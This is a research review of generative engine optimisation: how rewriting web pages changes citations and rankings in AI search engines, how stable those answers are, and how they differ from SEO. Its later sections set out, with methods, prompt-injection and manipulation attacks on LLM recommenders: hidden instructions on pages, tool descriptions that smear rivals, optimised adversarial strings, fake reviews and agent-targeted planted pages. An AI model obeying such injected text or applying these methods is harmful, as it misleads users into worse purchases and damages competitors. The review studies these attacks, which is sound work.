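The nine rewrites in the founding experiment were the researchers' guesses about what a model might like. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, instead built AutoGEO, a system that infers an engine's preferences from its answers. It works in these steps:

1. The engine answers a query from five documents, and AutoGEO picks the two whose visibility in the answer differs most.
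2. A language model compares the two documents and explains why one might have done better.
3. The model condenses each explanation into short insights.
4. It merges tens of thousands of insights into candidate rules, working in batches and then merging the results.
5. It filters out rules that are vague or look accidental.

The surviving rules resemble advice from a writing manual. One is to cover all the key aspects of a topic. Another, learned from shopping questions, is to give step-by-step instructions or clear recommendations.

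AutoGEO then rewrites pages to fit the rules, in one of two ways. The simpler version puts the rules in the instructions to a large commercial model. The cheaper version trains a small model, first on examples of the large model's rewrites and then by reinforcement learning, in which the small model writes several versions of a page and learns to favour those with above-average rewards. The reward for a version d is

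R(d) = R_out(d) + R_rule(d) + R_sem(d)

R_out measures the page's visibility in the engine's answer, R_rule is the proportion of rules the page follows, and R_sem measures whether the page keeps the key points of the original without contradicting them. AutoGEO puts the three on a common scale and adds them. The small model costs less than 1% as much to run as the large one.

On a Gemini engine answering research questions, the large-model version raised a page's share from 20.2% to 43.8%, and the small-model version raised it to 38.5%. The best of the nine older rewrites, which made the prose more fluent, raised it to 27.8%. Wu and colleagues give an average improvement of 35.99%. This works out as the mean of the two versions' gains over the fluent rewrite across three sets of questions, so it understates the improvement over leaving the page unchanged.

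Their comparison also partly replicates the founding experiment, using GEO-bench queries but a newer model and different documents. Adding quotations raised the share from 19.4% to 23.1%, a gain of 19%, which is less than half the original 41%. Adding statistics raised it by only 2%. A content owner who still follows the 2023 results would therefore be relying on effects that were smaller or almost absent on at least one later engine.

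The rules differed more between subjects than between engines. Wu and colleagues labelled each rule with keywords and compared the sets. On research questions, the rules for Gemini, GPT and Claude overlapped by 79% to 84%. On Gemini, the shopping rules overlapped by only 35% and 40% with the rules from the two general sets of questions. Rules learned on one engine still helped on another, though less than rules learned on that other engine.

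Wu and colleagues describe their rewriting as cooperative because it mostly preserved the quality of the answers. On Claude, however, citation precision fell from 96.5% to 85.0% for research questions with the large-model rewrites, though it rose for shopping questions. In all of these tests, the engine again received five documents, including the page AutoGEO had rewritten.

### From a larger share to a higher place

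A retailer may gain little from a larger share of the words in Alice's answer if the answer still lists its chair fourth. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how many places earlier an answer cited a page after a rewrite. A move from fourth place to second was a gain of 2. The study used about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents in six areas: retail products, video games, books, general web questions, news and debates. The rewrites included most of those from the founding experiment and two new ones. "Content improvement" combined several changes to style and content, and "LLM guidance" put a structured summary at the top of the page.

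Only three of 54 combinations of method and area showed a statistically significant gain on GPT-4o-mini. LLM guidance moved retail products up by an average of 0.36 places and video games by 0.24, and content improvement moved retail products up by 0.18. No method worked for questions about the web, news or debates. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method worked, and every method moved retail pages down on average.

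There could still be a useful effect where a result isn't significant, but most of the averages were within about a tenth of a place of zero. The averages also combined rises and falls. With LLM guidance, 26.2% of retail products moved up, 12.8% moved down and 61.0% stayed where they were. A retailer rewriting a single page therefore runs a real risk of lowering the product's ranking, even with the best method in the test.

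The order in which the model received the documents mattered far more. When Puerto and colleagues moved an unmodified retail page to the top of the context, GPT-4o-mini cited it 2.77 places earlier on average, nearly eight times the gain from LLM guidance. In news, where no rewrite helped, the same move led to citations 0.70 places earlier. Because a search system usually determines this order, they conclude that traditional SEO remains essential.

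They also tested what happens when competitors adopt the same method. With ten products per query, they increased the number of rewritten descriptions from one to ten. The average gain for each adopter fell steadily and approached zero when all ten had adopted it. This is close to arithmetic, since a list has only one first place and each product that moves up pushes another down. A seller might still feel compelled to optimise in order not to fall behind. (With hostile text in place of ordinary rewrites, the same competition can become a prisoner's dilemma.)

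Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, also measured changes in ranking position, but with longer and more realistic shopping queries. They adapted the queries from 13,746 requests on a Reddit forum about durable products and paired each with ten Amazon listings. Five language models ranked the ten listings before and after one was rewritten, under instructions to mark down manipulative text. For each rewriting method, the researchers averaged the change in position over the same 2,000 test queries.

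Seven language models first received a one-sentence request to make a product description rank higher. The results varied widely between rewriters. Across five ranking models, listings rose by an average of 0.56 places when GPT-5 rewrote them and 0.57 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but fell by 0.36 when GPT-4o-mini did.

The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 fifteen more specific instructions based on common advice. Only four matched or beat the one-sentence request, which had an average effect of −0.03 with GPT-4.1. The best, which imitates the format of a language model's output, raised a listing by 0.14 places, and adding a list of frequently asked questions raised it by 0.05. Among the other eleven, advertising language lowered a listing by 1.2 to 2.3 places, depending on the ranking model. Turning the description into a short story, which the researchers included as a deliberately bad idea,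 lowered it by more than four.

Bagga and colleagues had more success when they let a language model revise the instructions. The model tried each instruction on batches of queries and used the changes in rank to propose a better version. Performance improved in 63 of 75 combinations of instruction and ranking model. Although the fifteen original instructions were very different, the revised ones converged on similar advice, which was to match what buyers are likely to ask, include relevant keywords, make the text easy to scan and keep the facts. Three volunteers rated 100 of the rewrites for faithfulness to the original listing, and the average score was 91.1 out of 100.

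Most of that improvement, however, came from reducing the harm done by bad instructions. The revised storytelling instruction recovered about four places but still lowered listings on four of the five ranking models. On GPT-5, which had played no part in the revision, only four of the fifteen revised instructions raised a listing at all, and the best gained 0.11 places. The best revised instruction gained an average of about 0.29 places across all five models, roughly half the gain when GPT-5 rewrote listings using the one-sentence request. A seller may benefit more from using a better model than from finding a better instruction.

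### What a rewrite can cost before the answer

*SAGEO Arena* found that rewriting only a page's body text lowered its chances at retrieval, reranking and citation. For each query, Kim and colleagues chose a page that had reached the last stage, rewrote it without reference to the query, put it back among the other documents and reran the whole search. The results suggest that rewriting affects a page's search ranking more than Aggarwal and colleagues had expected.

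The losses came mainly from changes in vocabulary. The default retriever uses BM25, a formula that scores a page by how often the query's words occur in it, with an adjustment for length. A rewrite that replaces "sleeping" with "somnolence" no longer matches the word "sleeping" in a query. Longer text can also make the remaining matches count for less. AutoGEO, the most successful method when the engine already has the page, did worst here because its rewrites were long. They cut the proportion of pages that reached the top 20 retrieved results from 58% to 37%, and the proportion cited from 50% to 39%.

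These losses depend on the retriever. When the researchers replaced BM25 with a retriever that compares meanings as vectors, the average loss at retrieval fell from 9% to 2%, and AutoGEO's fell from 36% to 2%. Commercial engines probably combine both kinds of matching in unpublished proportions, so the loss from a rewrite could lie anywhere between these figures.

The design also exaggerates the damage at the reranking stage. The researchers selected every test page from the top ten, so a rewrite could push a page out but could not bring one in. Pages ranked just below the cut-off might have gained from the same rewrites. Still, many content owners would want to protect a top-ten position, and 5.8% of the pages slipped from tenth place to eleventh, where the model no longer received them.

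Changing only a page's title, summary, headings and machine-readable labels worked better, increasing presence in the top 20 by 22% and citations by 2%. These parts are short and dense with the words people search for. Once a page was in the context, though, most of the model's citations came from the body text.

Kim and colleagues used this difference to design a method that treats each stage separately. It puts important names and numbers in the title and summary, moves the main claim to the start of the body, and keeps each paragraph on topic. Presence in the top 20 rose from 58% to 75%, and the proportion of pages cited from 50% to 58%. This is the best evidence that careful optimisation can help across a whole pipeline, although the researchers tested their own method on their own pipeline. The earlier methods made gains in some subjects, but in shopping every one of them made product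 pages less likely to be cited.

### How the results fit together

The tests disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they cover different stages and count different things as success.

| Test | Stages covered | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Answer only | Share of words | 19.3% to 27.2% with the best rewrite |
| Wu and colleagues | Answer only | Share of words | 20.2% to 43.8% on research questions |
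| Puerto and colleagues | Answer only | Earlier citation | Significant gains in 3 of 54 combinations |
| Bagga and colleagues | Ranking of ten listings | Higher place | 4 of 15 common tips match or beat a simple request |
| *SAGEO Arena* | Retrieval, reranking and answer | Citation | 6% fewer with body rewrites, more with the staged method |

A page can take up more of an answer without being listed any higher. If an answer lists the retailer's chair fourth but describes it in 40 words instead of 20, its share of words rises and its place stays the same. Puerto and colleagues give this as the reason their results differ from those of the founding experiment, and it is a good one. They add that the founding experiment's position-adjusted scores already showed a general decline, which is less convincing. For added quotations, the adjustment lowers the score only from 27.8% to 27.2%, still far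 above the 19.3% for an unmodified page. The position weights are also mild, since the last sentence of a three-sentence answer keeps about half the weight of the first.

It is therefore well established that rewriting a page can change how much of an answer draws on it once the engine has retrieved it. Whether rewriting moves a product up a list depends on the model and the subject, and the change is usually less than one place. The evidence that rewriting helps an engine find a page mainly concerns titles and summaries, which SEO specialists have worked on for decades. Among the techniques reviewed, Martinez found none that consistently affected, over time and across platforms, whether engines find a page or what users do next.

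The tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are several generations old, and this adds to the uncertainty. The shift between 2023 and the replication on Gemini shows that how models respond to content can change. Newer models might be harder to influence with superficial changes, or might respond more strongly to specific evidence, but we can't tell which from these tests.

### Evidence from visitor traffic

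Most companies care about visibility because they hope it will bring visitors and sales. Optimisers often support their claims by comparing visits from ChatGPT before and after their work, but many sites would have received more visits anyway because ChatGPT's audience has grown. If visits to a company's optimised pages triple while visits to comparable pages double, the optimisation explains at most a 1.5-fold increase.

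*Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) attempts to separate the effect of GEO, also called answer engine optimisation, from the effect of ChatGPT's own growth. It uses server logs and web analytics from a live site to test whether the trend in visits changed when the optimisation began, with a comparison group on the same domain to remove the effect of ChatGPT's growth. The researchers report a conservative range for the effect rather than a raw multiple of the growth in visits, which they argue would mislead because it includes ChatGPT's growth.

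To check the estimate, the researchers repeated the analysis with false start dates, when no optimisation had taken place. If false dates often produce an effect as large as the one found with the real date, that effect could be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that even a clear result would be weaker evidence than one from a randomised trial. The site's owners made the changes as a product decision, so something else they did at the time could have contributed. The logs also record only clicks, so they would miss someone who read a recommendation in ChatGPT and bought the product in a shop.

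## How it differs from manipulating search rankings

Companies have manipulated search rankings for decades, for example by stuffing pages with keywords or building networks of sites that link to one another. Text written for generative engines often passes through the same search indexes, so the two practices have much in common. They differ in what a manipulator can gain, which features of a page help, how long the effect lasts and how easily a user can question the result. Google and many practitioners think these differences are too small to justify a separate name.

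### A place in a list and a part of an answer

On a results page, the chair retailer competes for a position, and if it falls from third place to sixth, Alice can still find it by scrolling. In a generative engine, it competes for part of a single text, and most of the pages the engine fetches get no visible part in it. *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) reports an analysis by the consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan in which ChatGPT cited 3.1% of 3,554 retrieved pages. The share was higher in the logs that Amani and colleagues collected, but most pages still went uncited.

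Manipulating a language model also offers more ways to harm a competitor. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr write that they know of no clear black-hat method for lowering a competitor's page in a conventional search ranking, other than removing links to it. A retailer can normally push a competitor down only by ranking above it, but it can also argue against the competitor directly in text that a model reads.

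### Which signals count

A conventional search engine relies heavily on evidence from outside the page, such as links from other sites. A language model writes its answer from the text in its context, which mostly leaves out those links.

Martinez describes two experiments on what matters at that point. Wan and colleagues gave models pages that disagreed about a question and varied the pages' text. The models strongly favoured pages that addressed the question directly, and often gave this more weight than signs of credibility that people value, such as scientific references or a neutral tone. Vishwakarma and colleagues ran 252,000 trials on six models to test which of 18 factors determined the document a model cited first. Relevance to the question and position in the context mattered most. Explicit prices and recent dates helped, while formatting alone had little effect. The models chose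 between only two documents, so the experiment can't show how a page would perform in competition with the rest of the web.

A site's reputation can still help at the retrieval stage, but how much depends on the engine. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025 and compared the ordinary results with the sources of AI Overviews (the generated answers Google places above those results) and of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The top ordinary result came from one of the world's 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for the top source in AI Overviews and 32.6% for the top source in Gemini.

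A lesser-known site might therefore do better in Google's AI products than in its list of links, but this doesn't hold for every AI system. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) sent 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and five generative systems. Among sources that appeared in a ranking of the million most visited sites, the median rank was 2,352nd for ordinary Google results, 5,647th for Perplexity's Sonar and 1,124th for GPT-4o with an optional search tool. The GPT-4o system's sources were therefore typically better known than those in Google's ordinary results.

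### What happens to old spam

If the signals differ, tricks designed for search engines should work less well on generative ones. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, tested this with 1,000 spam pages that had reached Google's top 50 results for some keyword. There were 200 pages for each of five techniques:

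- keyword stuffing
- link farms, which are networks of low-quality sites that link to one another
- cloaking, which shows search crawlers one page and visitors another
- redirection through vulnerable pages on reputable sites
- semantic confusion, which hides a promotion inside copied legitimate text

The researchers sent each keyword three times to nine generative engines and recorded the stage at which the spam page dropped out. On average, the engines didn't search for 15.7% of the keywords. When they did search, 98.2% of the spam pages were missing from the retrieved results, and the final answer left out 85.2% of those that remained. The share that got through all three stages was 0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148 = 0.0022, or about two in 1,000. Semantic confusion did best, and keyword stuffing never got past retrieval.

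Some of this resistance is accidental. ChatGPT did not search for 75.8% of the keywords, and in most of those cases it had mistaken the keyword for a statement. The 98.2% figure is also hard to interpret without a comparable figure for legitimate pages. Several of the engines used search services other than Google, and a legitimate page ranked 40th on Google would often be missing from another service's first ten results too.

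Chen and colleagues then tested techniques designed for generative engines. They built 450 blog sites under one domain, each promoting a different brand of the same kind of product, and asked engines to recommend products from that domain. Fifty sites had plain pages, 50 used semantic confusion, and the other 350 were split equally among seven new techniques. If technique made no difference, each of the nine groups would account for about 11% of successes.

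Pages with shortened paragraphs made up 28% of the test pages Perplexity retrieved and 37.5% of the test pages it cited. Pages stuffed with queries that an engine was likely to generate made up 20% of retrievals and 25% of citations. Plain pages made up 7% of retrievals and were never cited, and pages using semantic confusion were neither retrieved nor cited. Text written for the engine can therefore be retrieved and cited even when old spam techniques fail.

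The size of the advantage is uncertain, however. Perplexity's citation shares are all multiples of 12.5%, so they may be based on as few as eight citations. The test pages did not compete with the rest of the web, and ChatGPT and Gemini refused to open them. Chen and colleagues also conclude that link-based tactics become less effective when the model writes the answer. Their own figures are mixed, because the citation share for pages with many internal links rose slightly on four of the six engines that cited any test pages.

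Stuffing a page with predicted queries is a variation on keyword stuffing in which the optimiser has to guess the wording of the engine's queries instead of the user's.

### How long a success lasts

The audits measure stability with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of pages that two lists share by the number of different pages in both:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A score of 1 means that the lists contain the same pages, and 0 means that they share none.

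| Same query sent twice | Ordinary Google results | AI Overviews | Gemini | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.46 | Grossman and colleagues |
| From a phone and a computer | 0.69 | 0.55 | Not applicable | Grossman and colleagues |
| About two months apart | 0.45 | 0.18 | Not given | Kirsten and colleagues |

If two lists are equally long and have a Jaccard similarity of J, the share of one list that reappears in the other is 2J / (1 + J). A page in Google's ordinary results had roughly a 62% chance of still being there two months later, compared with about 31% for a page used as a source for an AI Overview. These are approximations from average scores, and Google may have changed its systems between the two runs. Schulte and colleagues found similar instability over shorter periods. According to Martinez, their daily scores across four engines were about 0.34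 to 0.42, and repeating a prompt within 24 hours gave similar scores.

Small changes in a query's wording also affect AI Overviews more than ordinary search results. Grossman and colleagues made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's", and compared the sources returned before and after. They used rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical lists, and gives more weight to the top of each list. The score was 0.74 for ordinary results and 0.49 for AI Overviews. The text of an AI Overview changed more when its sources changed more.

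The conclusion of an answer sometimes changes too. Kirsten and colleagues asked questions that could be answered yes, no or mixed, and repeated them after five minutes. They set the models' adjustable randomness to zero where possible, but between 9% and 27% of the answers still changed category, depending on the engine. One AI Overview stated that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, then five minutes later stated that it does.

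A manipulator who wants one page cited every time will therefore find a generative engine less dependable than a results page. Someone who wants to spread a claim may be less affected, because a claim that appears on many pages could remain in the answers even when the cited pages change. Neither audit tested this, but Kirsten and colleagues found that the range of topics in the answers stayed largely stable over the two months while the sources changed.

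Text that enters a model's training data or an assistant's memory can keep influencing answers after the original page is removed. Conventional search rankings have no close equivalent. When Kirsten and colleagues searched for the cause of the boxer Ricky Hatton's death, GPT-4o with optional search lacked recent information and reported that he was alive. This error shows that old information can persist in a model, but it doesn't show that planted text does. Neither audit tested this by removing a page and tracking the answers afterwards.

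Information a model already has may also affect what it searches for. In 21 of the 27 ChatGPT conversations that Mohanadasan examined, the first search named a brand that the user hadn't typed. No results had come back yet, so those names probably came from the model's weights or from stored notes about the user. Rijo reports that brands named in the searches appeared in the answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands found only in the retrieved pages. The sample is small, and well-known brands would be more likely to appear in the answer anyway.

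### Whether answers are harder to contest

Wen and colleagues argue that generated answers are less contestable than search results. By contestability they mean the ability of the people affected to understand and challenge how a system selects its recommendations. Their argument has four premises:

1. People tend to trust fluent automated advice and treat it as the baseline for a decision.
2. The engine selects its evidence out of sight, so users can't see why an option appears or what the engine left out.
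3. Asking the engine for an explanation doesn't help, because the same hidden process produces the explanation.
4. Offering several options doesn't help either, because users still can't see the wider set from which the engine chose them.

They conclude that whoever influences which pages enter the context gains power that users can't easily check. They add that if many people rely on the same engine, a small change in that selection could alter many answers at once.

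The evidence for the first premise is indirect. Wen and colleagues cite research on automation from 1997, long before chatbots. More recently, the Pew Research Center found that only 1% of Google users who encountered an AI Overview clicked a link in it, according to Communications of the ACM's *Answer Engines Redefine Search*. Users may skip the links because they trust the overview or because they don't care enough to check it. Many people don't open search results either. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* gives an estimate that as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website, but this includes searches with AI Overviews, so it doesn't show how people treat a plain list of links.

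The audits give more support to the second premise. AI Overviews display three sources unless the user opens the full list. Grossman and colleagues describe an Overview that declared Jake Paul the winner of a boxing match that had not yet happened. The Overview cited several sources, but only one, a satirical Facebook post, claimed he had won. A reader would have had to open the sources to learn that the others didn't support the answer.

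A list of links also lets readers see when sources disagree. For the yes-or-no questions, Kirsten and colleagues labelled each of the top ten ordinary search results separately, and all ten took the same position for only 16% of questions. The generative engines gave a plain yes or no in 74% of their answers. How often an engine answers this way depends partly on the product's design. On debate questions, 33.4% of AI Overviews opened with a yes or no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers.

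Wen and colleagues argue that citations show users only the evidence a generative engine selected. Users can check an answer against those citations, much as they would check search results, but they can't browse the pages the engine rejected, although they can run a separate search. A conventional search engine doesn't explain its ranking either, but it lets users skip the first result and continue to the second page. The difference is therefore one of degree, and it is largest for users who never look beyond the answer.

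The point about scale fits less well with the audits. If people who ask the same question at the same time often get different sources, a planted page will reach only some of them. It could still change the average answer across millions of users, but the abrupt, uniform shift that Wen and colleagues fear seems less likely.

### Whether GEO is SEO under another name

Google says in its guide for website owners that established SEO practices still apply to its generative features. Search Engine Journal quotes the guide's conclusion that optimising for these features is "thus still SEO", and notes that Google employees have said the same at conferences. The trade press has largely accepted this view, as in CMSWire's *Google's AI Search Playbook Is Here* (2026). The argument is that Google's core ranking systems also retrieve the pages for its AI answers, so what helps a page in Search should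 help it there too.

The audits seem to contradict this. Grossman and colleagues compared the pages in ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.18 between ordinary results and AI Overviews, 0.16 between ordinary results and Gemini, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. Each list had about nine pages, so a score of 0.18 means that two lists shared fewer than three pages. For short shopping queries, the scores were 0.06 to 0.08. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the domains in AI Overviews were missing from the ordinary top ten, and 27% from the top 100.

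But both audits compared the AI sources with the ordinary results for the user's own words, while Google's AI features also send queries of their own. A page about chairs for lower back pain could rank first for one of those queries and still be outside the top 100 for "best office chair". When Chen and colleagues sent the engines' rewritten queries to Google, 98.16% failed to return the spam page that Google had ranked for the original keyword. Ordinary pages would probably drop out of the results less often, because spammers tune their pages to exact keywords.

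Low overlap between two systems' results also doesn't prove that they need different kinds of optimisation. Google and Bing are both conventional search engines, and optimising a page for either is called SEO. Yet Grossman and colleagues found a rank-biased overlap of 0.14 between their ordinary results for 100 queries, lower than the 0.23 between Google's ordinary results and AI Overviews on the full set of queries.

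The audits therefore undermine the idea that ranking high for the obvious query leads to citations, but they don't contradict Google's account of retrieval. Other evidence supports that account, including the losses in *SAGEO Arena* when rewrites ignored retrieval and the importance of a page's position in the context.

Google's position is weaker outside its own search features. The guide describes Google's systems, not ChatGPT or Claude, and even Google's chatbot, Gemini, can leave out a page that ranks well. Grossman and colleagues identified 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and Nature, that each appeared for at least 20 queries in both ordinary results and AI Overviews but never in Gemini's sources. All of them block Google-Extended, a control that lets sites withhold their content from Gemini. Gemini therefore has to rely on other pages for questions on which those publishers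 would have been good sources, however well the publishers rank in Search.

SEO is also little help in predicting which claims a model will repeat and which product it will recommend after retrieval. It does not explain answers that the model gives without searching.

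## Text that makes a model favour one competitor over another

Text meant to make a model choose one option over its competitors can affect the model only once it is in the model's context. Most experiments on such preference manipulation insert the text directly and don't examine how a seller would get it there.

Sellers can use three main kinds of text to make a model favour their product. Open persuasion is visible text that argues for the product, truthfully or not. It might leave out a drawback, disparage a competitor or repeat the wording of a likely question. Hidden instructions, such as the camera maker's white text, are prompt injections that people don't see. Machine-optimised strings are sequences of characters that a program has adjusted until the model ranks the product first, and they often look like gibberish.

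To make such a string, the program adds a row of placeholder characters to the product description and tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

L = −log P(desired ranking | question, product descriptions)

P is the probability that the model writes a list with the seller's product at the top. If P rises from 1% to 50%, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7. The program estimates how changing each part of the string would affect the loss, makes a change that should lower it, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The calculation requires the model's weights, which are public for some models but not for GPT, Claude or Gemini. A seller who wants to influence those models has to optimise the string on a public model and hope it also works on them.

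A program can also search for ordinary sentences that have this effect. A language model writes candidate passages, the target model ranks the products, and the program keeps the passages that move the seller's product up the ranking. The resulting text reads like normal advertising copy.

### Invented cameras and favoured tools

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr tested hidden instructions on commercial search engines in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They put 50 pages about fictitious cameras, books and news stories on their own website, hid instructions on some of them, and questioned Bing Copilot and Perplexity. The pages would not have come up for an ordinary question, so the researchers told the engines to look on that site. The engines fetched the pages themselves but didn't have to find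 them among the rest of the web.

In one test, Bing could recommend several cameras, choosing among invented ones and real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm. It recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time without an attack and 59.4% of the time with one, compared with 57.9% for the real cameras. A hidden instruction could therefore make up for the lack of a known brand. The 34.0% baseline may be too low. One version of the test included attacks for three invented cameras but not for a fourth. If the figure comes from that fourth camera, it would probably have been higher without competition from the other three.

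The attacks also worked by making Bing recommend competitors less often. When only two invented cameras competed, Bing recommended both every time until an attack was added for one of them. Bing was then 2.5 times as likely to recommend that camera as the other, entirely because it recommended the other less often.

Nestaas and colleagues ran a similar test on plugins, which are outside tools that an assistant can call, such as a news service. The assistant chooses between tools by reading a short description of each. Changing the description made some plugins up to 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as a comparable competitor, and in some cases raised the selection rate from 0% to over 90%. Extreme claims, such as accusing the providers of all the other tools of serious crimes, worked even without an instruction to choose the attacker's tool, but ordinary boasting did not. The researchers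 gave the models all the descriptions, so the models did not have to search for the plugins.

The attack text doesn't have to be on the page it promotes. The researchers hid an instruction on one news page to make Bing cite only a different outlet. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for instructions on the promoted product's own page. In 80% of the successes, Bing never mentioned the page that contained the instruction, which could help a company deny involvement. The attack worked best from the last page Bing read, so a high search rank may be less useful to an attacker than to an honest seller.

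One small test asked about a laboratory without naming a website. The researchers had put an instruction in a footnote on the laboratory's GitHub page, telling models to describe that page as the only reliable source about the group. Three models on Perplexity repeated the required sentence in all 23 runs in which they read the page, and Bing Copilot gave a similar answer in all five of its runs. This shows that the attack can work through an ordinary web search, but the page already ranked near the top in searches for the laboratory and had few competing pages. Microsoft acknowledged the researchers' report in 2024 and began adding protections, so the figures may not apply to its current products.

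### From strings to persuasive prose

Two other studies from 2024 introduced the methods that later researchers built on. Kumar and Lakkaraju used machine-optimised strings to move fictitious coffee machines to the top of a model's recommendations, which required the model's weights. Pfrommer and colleagues used an automated search that needed only the model's answers. According to Martinez, the resulting text raised a product by about three places on a commercial Perplexity model, but the researchers gave the model the pages' addresses. In both studies, the researchers supplied the text to the model.

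*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects for a method called CORE. The researchers collected lists of ten products from Amazon's search results in 15 categories and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3. The target was always the last product on the list. Without any changes, it never came first, because the models mostly kept the order they received. With the best version of CORE, it came first 80.3% of the time and in the top three 86.6% of the time.

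CORE's most successful versions use readable text. The target model drafts an argument for the desired ranking, and the program appends it to the product's description and asks the model to rank the list. If the result isn't close enough to the desired ranking, the model revises the draft and the program tries again. The text can be a reasoned comparison, which worked better on GPT-4o and Claude 4, or a fake customer review, which worked better on Gemini and Grok.

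The 80.3% figure is a poor guide to what a seller could achieve. Jin and colleagues gave the model the full list and tuned the text against the same question and nine competitors. A real seller would not know which products an engine will retrieve, or in what order. Starting from last place also leaves the most room for improvement.

Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared 15 methods under the same conditions. (Their benchmark is unrelated to the set of queries called GEO-bench from the founding GEO experiment.) They used 729 targets, nearly all of them products, in lists of seven to ten items, and again handed the text to the models. Each model ranked every list in ten random orders, and the researchers took the target's median rank. They measured success as

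gain = (r_before − r_after) / (L − 1)

where L is the length of the list. Moving from last place to first is a gain of 1. In a list of ten, a gain of 0.1 is nine-tenths of a place.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Gain on Llama 3.1 8B | Moved into first place on Llama | Gain on GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for persuasive text | The model's rankings | 0.179 | 24% | 0.096 |
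| General improvement of the text | Nothing | 0.125 | 22% | 0.082 |
| Added quotations | Nothing | 0.105 | 15% | 0.071 |
| One persuasive passage, written without feedback | Nothing | 0.053 | 7% | 0.053 |
| StealthRank, an optimised string | Llama's weights | 0.031 | 10% | 0.034 |
| RAF, an optimised string | Llama's weights | 0.026 | 6% | 0.013 |
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's optimised string | Llama's weights | 0.013 | 0% | −0.002 |

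The optimised strings did worst, although their makers had the most access to the model. This is probably because the program optimises a string for one exact prompt, and Nimase and colleagues tested it with another. An attacker who knew a shopping assistant's prompt might do much better. Kumar and Lakkaraju's method has the weakest evidence in the table, because its published code produced usable strings for only 30 of the products.

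The automated search raised rankings the most, by about 1.6 places in a list of ten on Llama. But its lead over a general improvement of the text was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A seller who hires a good copywriter may therefore get most of the benefit without attacking anything, which is one reason it is hard to separate optimisation from manipulation.

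The testing procedure also had a large effect. For the same StealthRank texts, Nimase and colleagues measured an average gain of 0.25 with StealthRank's own evaluation program and 0.05 under the shared conditions. The two programs differed in several ways, including the wording of the question, the layout of the list and the handling of product order, and the researchers did not test these differences separately. CORE was not one of the 15 methods, so nobody knows how much of its success would remain under the shared conditions.

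### Products that fail the user's requirements

In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues promoted products that were worse for the user than another option or failed a firm requirement, since a higher rank does no harm if the product suits the user. They wrote 600 shopping requests in six categories, including office chairs and baby monitors, and used ChatGPT's shopping research to collect products and sources. They then gave the stored sources, about 3,900 words per request, to other models, which didn't have to search for anything themselves. In each test, one source, supposedly from the seller, contained the manipulation, and the rest were truthful.

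The table compares a truthful version of the seller's text with the average of eight realistic attacks.

| Model | Target in top three, truthful text | Target in top three, attack | First choice fails a firm requirement, truthful text | First choice fails a firm requirement, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 16.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 24.2% | 83.7% |
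| Devstral Small 2 | 12.7% | 90.9% | 41.1% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6% | 72.6% | 23.0% | 73.4% |

The largest increase was 83.2 percentage points, on Devstral. These effects are far larger than those in *GEO-BENCH*, probably because attackers could falsely claim that an item met the user's exact needs. *GEO-BENCH* used a generic request for a type of item, which gave sellers no specific requirement to lie about.

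Text could raise a target's ranking without hidden commands. On Gemma, the most effective text was a selective comparison that left out a drawback and used evidence-like language. It put the target in the top three 84.0% of the time, compared with 76.3% for text that addressed the model directly. Text with instructions did clearly better only on Devstral. A filter that removes instructions would therefore miss much of this manipulation.

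In Wen, Liu and colleagues' tests on Gemma, the product entered the top three 92.8% of the time when the answer did not acknowledge its shortcoming, and 58.6% of the time even when it did. The attacks rarely removed all the best options. At least one stayed in Gemma's top three in 67.9% of cases, compared with 71.2% with the truthful text. A user who compared all three recommendations could often still find a good one, although the first was usually the wrong product.

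### Advertisements aimed at agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task for a user, for example by comparing listings and searching the web. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a seller to influence agents. The seller invents a substance and states in its listing that the product is free of it. The claim is true, and the listing contains no instructions or criticism of competitors. The seller also plants web pages that link the substance to serious illness. The agent doesn't recognise the name, so it searches for it and finds these pages. To protect the user, it marks down every product that doesn't carry the same assurance.

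An invented word makes the search results easy to control because no legitimate page uses it. It also avoids contradicting the model's training data. A model would reject a claim that a familiar, harmless ingredient is dangerous, but it can't reject an invented term on the same grounds, since new substances and practices do appear after training ends.

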